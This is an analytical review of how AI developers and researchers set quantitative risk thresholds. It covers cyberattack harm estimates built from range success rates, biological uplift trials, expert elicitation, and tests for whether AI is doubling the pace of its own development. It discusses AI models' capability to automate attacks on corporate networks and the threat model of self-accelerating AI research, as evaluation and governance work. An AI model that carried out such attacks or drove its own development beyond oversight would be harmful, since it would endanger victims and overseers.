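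A much higher limit does give a cutoff. Take $60 billion a year, which nobody has proposed but which happens to fall where the range results make a difference. The cutoff is then a success rate of 34%, so GPT-5.5 is below it and Mythos Preview is above. This depends on the assumption that AI increases the number of phishing attempts by 20%. Changing only that assumption gives these results:

| Increase in phishing attempts | Cutoff on the range | GPT-5.5 (20%) | Mythos Preview (60%) |
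|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | Below | Below |
| 15% | 50% | Below | Above |
| 20% | 34% | Below | Above |
| 25% | 18% | Above | Above |

To classify a model by its skill at attacking corporate networks, an evaluator would need to know the growth in phishing to within a few percentage points.

The $500 billion baseline matters even more, because every dollar estimate scales with it. If the true baseline is below about $375 billion, even a model that always succeeded on the range would stay under the $60 billion limit, and if it is above about $600 billion, even a model that always failed would exceed that limit. The 90% interval extends well below $375 billion and well above $600 billion.

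The success rate is also uncertain. The earlier result, 3 completions in 10, would put Mythos Preview below the 34% cutoff. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate for this kind of attack by multiplying the chances of completing each stage, mostly using figures from an earlier study of ransomware. This gave 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% measured on the range, and they do not resolve the disagreement.

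Their conclusion that public access would cause more than $1 billion of additional harm is more robust. With a baseline of only $100 billion, the additional harm is still $13.6 billion. They ignore the help that AI gives to defenders, but if defenders cancelled out all the additional low-skill crime, about $18 billion of additional harm would remain. The conclusion depends on their guesses about how many more attacks AI would enable, but those guesses could be several times too high without changing it.

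Harm also depends on who can use the model. To bring harm below the $1 billion limit, safeguards would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API allows. Anterola and colleagues estimate $0.32 billion in harm if access is limited to vetted users and almost none if the model is used only inside the company. The same model can exceed the limit under one form of release but not another. But the estimate for vetted users relies on guesses about how well vetting works, such as that it cuts the exposure to the least skilled criminals by a factor of 1,000.

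Anterola and colleagues propose that safeguards start when a model completes the range at all, using fixed software and a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process). They base this cutoff on the change from no completions to some, not on their harm calculation, and say the rule "would stand even if the expected-harm figures were revised". The harm calculation helps explain why that change matters.

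Whether a model meets a cutoff of "more than zero" depends on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues therefore want to fix the number of attempts beforehand. To guard against a lucky success, they also require the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This adds no protection, because the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once, and is about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts.

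### No cutoff for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues use the same equation for biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties instead of dollars, but they assign no values to the number of attacks or the harm from each. They conclude that the evidence is too limited to set a cutoff.

Researchers can check their estimates about cybercrime against breach reports, victim surveys and databases of known flaws. For sophisticated biological attacks, experts can estimate how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to succeed, and careful questioning can make those estimates more consistent. But such attacks are so rare that there is almost no record to check the estimates against.

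Existing tests also cover the wrong stages of an attack. An attacker must complete several stages, including planning, obtaining materials, production and delivery, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at planning and a 1% chance at the laboratory work, which gives an overall chance of 0.5%. A model that made the planning perfect would only double that chance, to 1%, while one that made the laboratory work certain to succeed would multiply it by 100, to 50%. Most biological tests for AI measure knowledge and planning, and models already score near the maximum on some of them. Few tests cover the later, more physical stages.

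Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can also understate the danger. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Experts disagree about how many such alternatives exist. Physical barriers may weaken as laboratories become more automated, so a low estimate made today could soon be out of date.

Anterola and colleagues instead describe what a future cutoff would require. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer simulation would combine their estimates into a range of possible values for the overall uplift. Safeguards would start if the 90th percentile of that range exceeded a set level, such as doubling the attacker's chance of success, so a 10% chance of uplift that large would be enough. The model would also have to help at the stages that currently hold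 attackers back. Experts have not yet made estimates for those stages.

### Asking experts what a score means

Evaluators need to estimate an attacker's chance of success from a test score, and where data are lacking they often ask experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) compares this to the nuclear industry, which also relies on expert estimates. Its method divides capability into steps, each represented by a benchmark task. Experts estimate the value of every risk factor at each step, first alone and then again after discussing their answers.

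In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company. The researchers told them that the chance without AI was 25%. They showed the experts five tasks from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and asked for each task how the chance would change if that task were the hardest the group's AI model could solve. The researchers measured a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve it.

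The experts worked in two separate groups. These are the average final answers from the five people who gave estimates for all five tasks, three in group A and two in group B:

| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

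Suppose a policy treats a 35% chance of success as intolerable. Group A's answers put the cutoff at the 42-minute task, and group B's put it at the 5.5-hour task. Both groups had the same information about the tasks and would rank AI models in almost the same order of danger.

The two groups disagreed about what the tasks showed. Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than solving isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind won't help, and recommend evaluations closer to real attacks.

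Discussion brought people closer together within each group but not across the two. On the four-hour task, the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points before discussion to 25 afterwards. If everyone had been in group A's discussion, the study might have reported a fairly confident consensus. With only five people, though, the study is weak evidence of what cybersecurity experts in general believe.

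Anterola and colleagues exclude Cybench from their own calculation because it can no longer separate the best models, which now solve about 93% of it.

A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covered whole attacks instead of one step. Nine experts estimated the risk from ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had about 50 sets of estimates to make, covering ten risk factors at five levels of difficulty. Each set included a best guess, a low and a high value, and a degree of confidence. The experts agreed more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage done, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, and a cutoff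 for a dangerous capability would probably lie among the harder tasks.

Experts who were far from the group's average should arguably have been less certain, but only some were. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their uncertainty range varied from 0.08, which is almost no connection, to 0.8. The widths are therefore a poor guide to how much to trust each answer.

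Collecting human estimates takes weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts in nine attack scenarios. In the scenario that people had also assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the calculation multiplies the factors together. If two quantities are each 70% lower than the human estimates, the total is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the human total. In some cases, the human and simulated estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

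The simulated experts sometimes gave lower risk estimates for harder tasks, even though the prompt specified that the attacker's model could also do all the easier ones. A cutoff is therefore hard to solve for, since the estimated harm could cross the limit, fall below it and cross it again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on evaluating simulated panels before anyone uses them in a risk calculation. It cites an earlier study in which a language model's ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were biased upwards, so adding a fixed correction to simulated estimates probably wouldn't work everywhere.

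Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them is still worthwhile because experts can then see exactly where they disagree, which is harder with words like "significant".

### Combining evidence in a network

The larger study represents each attack as a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each one's probabilities depend on the quantities that feed into it. Evaluators can enter a new test result and recalculate everything that depends on it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to set and apply limits on risk. It illustrates the approach with phishing but does not propose a particular limit.

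Suppose an attacker has a 25% chance of success alone and a 40% chance with a helpful model. Evaluators give a new model a 30% chance of being helpful, so they estimate the attacker's chance of success with it at 29.5%. The model then passes a test that 80% of helpful models and 20% of unhelpful models would pass. This result raises the chance that the model is helpful to 63% and the attacker's estimated chance of success to about 34%, which would exceed a limit of 33%.

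Other evaluators might have started with a 20% chance that the model was helpful. The same test result would raise that to 50% and the attacker's chance of success to 32.5%, which is below the limit. A network makes this disagreement visible and shows which further test would help settle it. But someone still has to supply the starting probabilities and estimate how often an unhelpful model would pass.

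### How often people ask

Some of the numbers in a harm calculation can come from records of how people use AI. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on the share of pass-or-fail results. Such a share depends on which questions the benchmark's designers included. To relate it to real use, Yu and colleagues propose

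calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

where the refusal rate is how often the model refuses harmful requests of a certain kind on a benchmark, and prevalence is the share of real requests that are of that kind. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column here follows from their formula:

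| Kind of request | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real requests | Answered, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The refusal rates look similar, but the model would answer about 800 times as many requests for sexual content as requests about self-harm. (The paper's own table gives about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which do not follow from its refusal rates and prevalences.)

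A frequency per million requests is an absolute quantity, so a developer could set a limit on it without comparing models. But it doesn't fully measure harm, because it leaves out how bad each answer would be. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

The method suits common harms better than rare catastrophes. A sample of ordinary conversations may contain no request from anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon, but one such person could matter more than thousands of other users. The method also measures how willing a model is to answer, not how capable it is. A model that refuses nothing but knows very little could have a high calibrated frequency and pose little danger.

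### Uplift trials

A more direct way to find out whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to let some people use it and compare them with others who can't. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the model, so the two groups should otherwise be similar on average. The difference in their success measures uplift. This difference also reflects how often people misunderstand the model's advice, fail to ask the right questions or lack practical skill, which can't be measured by testing the model alone.

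The two kinds of evidence can diverge widely, as they do in virology. By mid-2025, models had overtaken experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers the practical know-how of virologists. Experts score about 22%. According to figures that Anterola and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4 scored about 35% in May 2025 and GPT-5 about 41% in August. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached about 52%.

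Hong and colleagues tested whether models of that period helped novices in a real laboratory, in a randomised trial published in February 2026. The 153 participants were split into two groups of nearly equal size. About four people (5.2%) succeeded with access to models, compared with about five (6.6%) without. For individual tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

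Expert-level answers clearly did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. The estimate for individual tasks is consistent with anything from models slightly reducing novices' chances of success to models more than doubling them.

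Uncertainty about single tasks also grows when someone has to complete several in a row. If the same uplift applied to three tasks and success at one didn't affect the others, the estimate of 1.4 would become 2.7 for the whole sequence, and the interval would run from 0.4 to 18. (The upper figure is possible only if success was rare to begin with.)

The trial tested novices using models from mid-2025. It shows little about whether those models would have helped a trained biologist, who might be able to use advice that a novice could not. A finding of no uplift also wouldn't show that more capable models provide none. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of models released in 2026.

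Trials that stop at written plans are quicker. In a 2024 RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no significant difference between biological attack plans made with the language models of the time and plans made with the internet alone. Anthropic has also run trials, scoring protocols that people produced with and without its models. According to Anterola and colleagues, scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

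Anthropic published these results without confidence intervals, and the samples were small, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 probably means very little. Doubling the score also doesn't necessarily double the chance of success. If protocols scoring 40 and 80 out of 100 would both fail, though for different reasons, the higher score would leave the danger unchanged.

### What recent verdicts relied on

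Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help to people with basic technical training and CB-2 for help to stronger groups seeking far more destructive weapons. In May 2025, it treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1 because, given a set of results that included the 1.82-fold uplift, it could not confidently rule this out. It did not have to show that a novice could produce a weapon with the model's help. Anterola and colleagues describe the verdict as provisional and precautionary.

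For CB-2, Anthropic has relied more on experts' judgements of what people could do with a model. It decided in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. In its trials, no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. On another test, in predicting and designing biological sequences, the model did better than three-quarters of the human participants. Anthropic called that result an early indicator, necessary for crossing CB-2 but not sufficient.

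The threshold's wording was a problem too. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, also from April, Anthropic wrote that on a very literal reading "many models already" give significant help to people working on such weapons. It judged that this reading didn't match the risk it was concerned about, concluded that the model was below CB-2, and said it would probably revise the text. The verdict depended as much on interpreting the threshold as on measuring the model. A precise estimate of uplift would not have settled the question, because the policy does not say how much uplift is "significant".

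OpenAI has made similar precautionary decisions about biology. It treated GPT-5 as High, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

In cybersecurity, the tests are closer to what the threshold describes. OpenAI's High level covers automating end-to-end attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the cyber range tests something close to that. GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, which was fairly direct evidence for OpenAI's High classification. However, real networks have defenders who react, so the success rate on the range isn't the success rate of real attacks.

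OpenAI's later decision that Astra had reached Critical was also about what the model could do. A convincing demonstration could establish that without any estimate of how many attacks would follow or what they would cost. OpenAI needs those estimates when it decides who may use Astra, because the harm from the same capability depends on how many attackers can use it.

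## Thresholds on the rate of progress

Some capability thresholds depend on how fast AI is improving, regardless of what it can already do. Developers apply them to automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. Anterola and colleagues did not try to estimate the harm from automated AI research, because it has no precedent. They worry that it would make other dangers worse, since defences may struggle to keep up with each new model.

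Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's is an improvement as large as that from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which it does not quantify.

### What a "twice as fast" test requires

Suppose a developer's best model has a capability of C₁ at the start of one year, C₂ at the start of the next and C₃ a year after that. The pace has changed by a factor of

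(C₃ − C₂) / (C₂ − C₁)

The test compares two rates of progress by taking their ratio. Adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, and changing the unit multiplies both rates by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The test therefore needs no anchor. Similarly, a thermometer with evenly spaced marks but the wrong numbers can still show whether milk is warming twice as fast as before.

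The scale's marks do have to be evenly spaced, though. Suppose three models released at equal intervals have capabilities of 1, 2 and 4. The pace of progress doubles on this scale, but it is steady if we take base-2 logarithms, which are 0, 1 and 2. If we then take the square roots of those logarithms, we get 0, 1 and about 1.4, and progress slows down. All three scales put the models in the same order, so a ranking alone can't show whether progress sped up.

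Bond and Lang used the same freedom to turn a growing gap in reading scores between Black and white children into a shrinking one. If one group's average rises from 20 to 40 and another's from 10 to 25, the gap grows from 10 points to 15. But the ratio of the averages falls from 2 to 1.6, so the gap shrinks on a logarithmic scale. Judging whether the gap grew, like judging the pace of AI progress, depends on comparing two distances at different places on the scale.

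A doubling time also measures pace, using a logarithmic scale. If time horizons go from one hour to two to four in successive years, the doubling time stays at one year, but the yearly gain in hours doubles. "Progress is speeding up" could mean that the doubling time is getting shorter or only that time horizons grow by more hours each year, so anyone setting a threshold has to specify which.

Evaluators can compare rates of progress without choosing a particular scale if two companies cover the same range of capability. If one company took three years to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another took 18 months, the second was twice as fast on any scale that preserves the models' ranking. But the newest models go beyond the range earlier models covered, so evaluators have to compare recent progress with progress over a lower range.

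### The break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress in the capability estimates behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They took the models that were the best in the world when released and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, whose date they estimated from the data. The break fell in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, or from about 8 to 16 points a year on the published index. The ratio of the second slope to the first is 1.95 on either scale, just short of the twofold increase they were looking for. Epoch AI has since put the increase in the published index's rate of growth at about 90%.

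Ho and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. With moderate noise, it usually detected a twofold acceleration two to three months after it began. But when the data contained no acceleration, the method still found one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time in some conditions. If there were a 20% chance that progress had really sped up, and the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would raise that chance to only about 40%. The researchers therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

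The two slopes don't identify the cause of the change. Ho and colleagues suggest it was the arrival of models trained for chain-of-thought reasoning, because every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was one. But the estimated break came several months before the first of these models, so either its date is imprecise or something else was already speeding up progress.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

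Anthropic's policy, in the April 2026 version that Anterola and colleagues quote, has two conditions. The company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automating research or engineering, rather than to more staff or computing power, so that progress could accelerate further.

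Doubling here means making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9. In a year of doubled progress, it would grow by a factor of 81. This is a doubling on a logarithmic scale, but the raw increase in effective compute, from 1 to 81 instead of from 1 to 9, is ten times as large.

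To measure progress, Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, built mostly from internal benchmarks. It fits two straight lines, as Ho and colleagues did, but puts the breakpoint at a particular earlier model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, gives these results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026:

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
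|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The last ratio is high because only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the second line depends heavily on one gain. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but did not think AI was the cause. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, it traced the gains to particular advances by human researchers and interviewed the people involved. In an internal survey, one of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher. The slope also measures the work that went into building a model, so it couldn't show how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on its successors.

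Anthropic reached the same conclusion about later models. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did "not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration".

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review describes the threshold as an early warning.

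METR also estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

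Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also helped distinguish a lasting change of slope from a one-time jump, which can look like a faster pace for a while. For example, if a company's yearly scores are 10, 20, 30, 45, 55 and 65, the gain was larger in one year but the pace then went back to normal. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that this happened with Mythos Preview. The unreleased models that followed it fit a lasting change of slope better.

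### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Taken literally, this estimate makes it harder to conclude that AI has doubled the pace of progress. If the pace is 1.9 times its old value, the increase is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.18 times its old value, so AI has raised it by a factor of 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. Anthropic's first condition compares the actual pace with the pace expected without AI. Nobody can observe the latter, and the historical pace is only a stand-in for it.

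The historical pace may be a poor stand-in. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress may have been unusually slow during its baseline period, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is. But METR's main comparison begins in March 2024, around the time of the break that Ho and colleagues found, so a baseline from earlier years would probably have been lower. If the pace was 8 points a year before a break, 16 after it and 32 now, it has quadrupled from the earlier baseline but only doubled from the later one.

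Asking employees how much AI helps them doesn't establish whether the rate of progress has crossed a threshold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. Faster workers also don't speed up the whole company by the same factor, since experiments still take time and computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that making AI researchers' labour four times as fast would make progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

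Counting output has a similar weakness. A July note by METR (2026) lists reasons why Anthropic's much larger output of code might not mean much more research. AI may write longer programs for the same job, and people may ask it for programs nobody would have bothered to write before.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That may be true, but withholding the causes makes them the hardest part of the threshold to verify.

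Anthropic's most recent measurement, in November's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, is an acceleration of 1.88 times, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The company fitted its statistical model 100 times, and 32 of the fits gave a ratio of at least 2. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not double the pace of its research. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that these results can't rule out that the company has crossed a threshold of 2.

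The day after releasing the model, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. The announcement came in an update to its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision on the progress it expected from future models rather than the progress it had observed. The policy covers both, so Anthropic didn't have to decide whether 1.88 was close enough to 2.

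### Five times the trend for three months

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that all three companies could share, which is met when AI causes progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. They argue that this is equivalent to Anthropic's doubling sustained for a year. Three months at five times the normal pace brings 15 months of normal progress, and a year at twice the normal pace brings 24, so each brings 12 months more than usual.

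An evaluator would compare the newest model that set a company record on the ECI with an earlier record-setter from at least three months before. The current pace is the gain in score divided by the time between them, and the company crosses the threshold if this pace is at least five times the baseline. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, because comparing each year only with the previous one can hide gradual acceleration. If the annual pace goes from 10 points to 15, 22 and then 33, it is never more than about 1.5 times the previous year's, but the last is 3.3 times the first.

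They applied the test to Mythos Preview, using scores read off a graph in its system card. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's index, up from 145 for Opus 4.5 about four and a half months earlier, which is a pace of 43.6 points a year. Their baseline was 16.4 points a year, measured from Claude 3 Opus (122) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138). The recent pace is 2.66 times the baseline, well below 5. If the recent pace is measured from Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview, the ratio is 3.29.

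For scores that grow exponentially, Anterola and colleagues suggest using the logarithm of the score. They don't do this for Mythos Preview because they consider the ECI's trend linear, but taking logarithms of the same four scores would lower the ratio from 2.66 to 2.26. If Epoch AI's convention had made every score 100 points lower, the ratio would still be 2.66 without logarithms, but 1.48 with them. Whether the ratio exceeded a threshold of 2 would then depend on an arbitrary starting point. Logarithms make sense for quantities with a true zero, such as hours or effective compute, and the ECI doesn't have one.

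The proposed test doesn't establish that AI caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether models are also improving faster at AI research, and whether the developer has started using much more computing power. They add that a faster pace might justify more safeguards whatever its cause, because other risks would grow faster too. That argument is persuasive if the worry is having too little time to prepare. But the cause matters if the worry is that AI will keep speeding up its own development, because an acceleration due to a single purchase of computers would not sustain itself.

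### Whether capability has equal intervals

All these tests assume that a one-point gain on the index represents the same gain in capability at every level. Critics reply that capability has no natural interval scale. Everyone agrees that a chef cooks better than a decent home cook, who cooks better than a beginner, but nobody can say whether going from beginner to home cook is as big an improvement as going from home cook to chef. The critics think AI capability is like this, and that the index's equal intervals come from the formula someone chose to fit.

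If every hour of time horizon represented the same amount of capability, the step from GPT-5 (about 2.3 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be more than four times as large as all the progress that led to GPT-5. Taking logarithms avoids this odd result, but that choice needs a justification.

One reply is that a badly distorted scale would be unlikely to produce such simple trends by accident. Ho and colleagues' formula contains no information about dates or computing power, yet the capability estimates it produces rise roughly in a straight line both over time and with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. However, a straight line through the models of 2020 to 2024 is evidence only about the part of the scale that those models covered. If the line bends upward in 2026, either progress has sped up or the scale is distorted at levels that no earlier model had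 reached.

Another reply is that the index predicts something outside itself, the length of tasks that models can complete. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion to human time, the pace before April 2024 corresponds to time horizons that double about every 6.4 months, and the later pace to a doubling every 3.3 months. On this measure, the claim that progress sped up means that models took about half as long to go from one-hour to two-hour tasks as they would have at the earlier pace. That claim can be true or false regardless of what capability is. The doubling time would be a good basis for a threshold if doublings of task length are what matter, but a doubling from one hour to two may add less danger than a doubling from one week to two.

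Defenders can also point to agreement between measures. Kwa, West and colleagues found that the doubling time of METR's horizons may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, an acceleration of 1.75 times, close to the 1.95 from the ECI. The critics suspect that both measures share a flaw. If the tests that separate recent models are more sensitive to small improvements than the older tests were, and the formulas don't fully correct for this, both measures would show an acceleration when the newer tests take over, even if progress were steady.

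The dispute matters less for sudden changes than for gradual ones. Suppose a score rises by 1 point a year until it reaches 10, then by 2 points a year. Squaring the scores or taking their logarithms changes the measured acceleration, but only slightly if the evaluator looks at a short period on either side of the break:

| Scale | Ratio using two years on each side | Ratio using one month on each side |
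|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Squares | 2.67 | 2.02 |
| Logarithms | 1.51 | 1.98 |

This works for any smooth change of scale, because over a short enough distance such a change stretches both sides of the break by nearly the same factor. A sharp break could still be an artefact, but only if the scale itself changes abruptly at that point, for instance because evaluators switched to new tests. Checking whether an acceleration also appears on a fixed set of tests can help rule this out.

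Real developers release too few models for anyone to measure progress month by month, so METR and Anthropic have to compare periods of a year or more. Over periods that long, the choice of scale matters. When the estimated ratio is 1.9 and the threshold is 2, stretching the upper part of the scale even slightly could push the ratio past the threshold.

### Whether progress fits a single number

A rate of progress also means less if models improve at different rates on different tasks. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models had improved more on hard tasks than a single rising ability would predict.

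In METR's data, recent gains seem to have shifted towards harder tasks. This shift would appear even if ability rose evenly across easy and hard tasks. Suppose an AI model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If its log-odds of success rise by 1 on both, its success rate rises by 6 percentage points on the easy tasks, where it had little room to improve, and by 13 on the hard ones. Meng and colleagues found that a statistical model that gives each AI model a single ability score reproduced most of the shift.

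The paper looks for a remaining effect in the results of 66 AI models on 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems that people had already labelled easy, medium or hard. It estimates each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then checks whether the model did better on the hard ones than that ability implied. Models released since September 2024 did better than implied by about 0.4 in log-odds on the most cautious assumption, which is enough to raise the success rate on hard problems from 18% to 25%.

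A single number therefore describes most of the progress in these data but slightly understates the gains on hard problems, so the measured pace can depend on the mix of tasks. An index that adds many hard programming problems just as models become unusually good at them would show a larger acceleration than an index of easier problems. The number's fit to the data doesn't show that it has equal intervals, because rescaling it would leave every predicted success rate the same.

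Meng and colleagues limit their conclusion to competitive programming. They could not run the same test on agents that carry out long tasks, because newer models usually come with newer scaffolds, and the existing results don't show which of the two caused the improvement.
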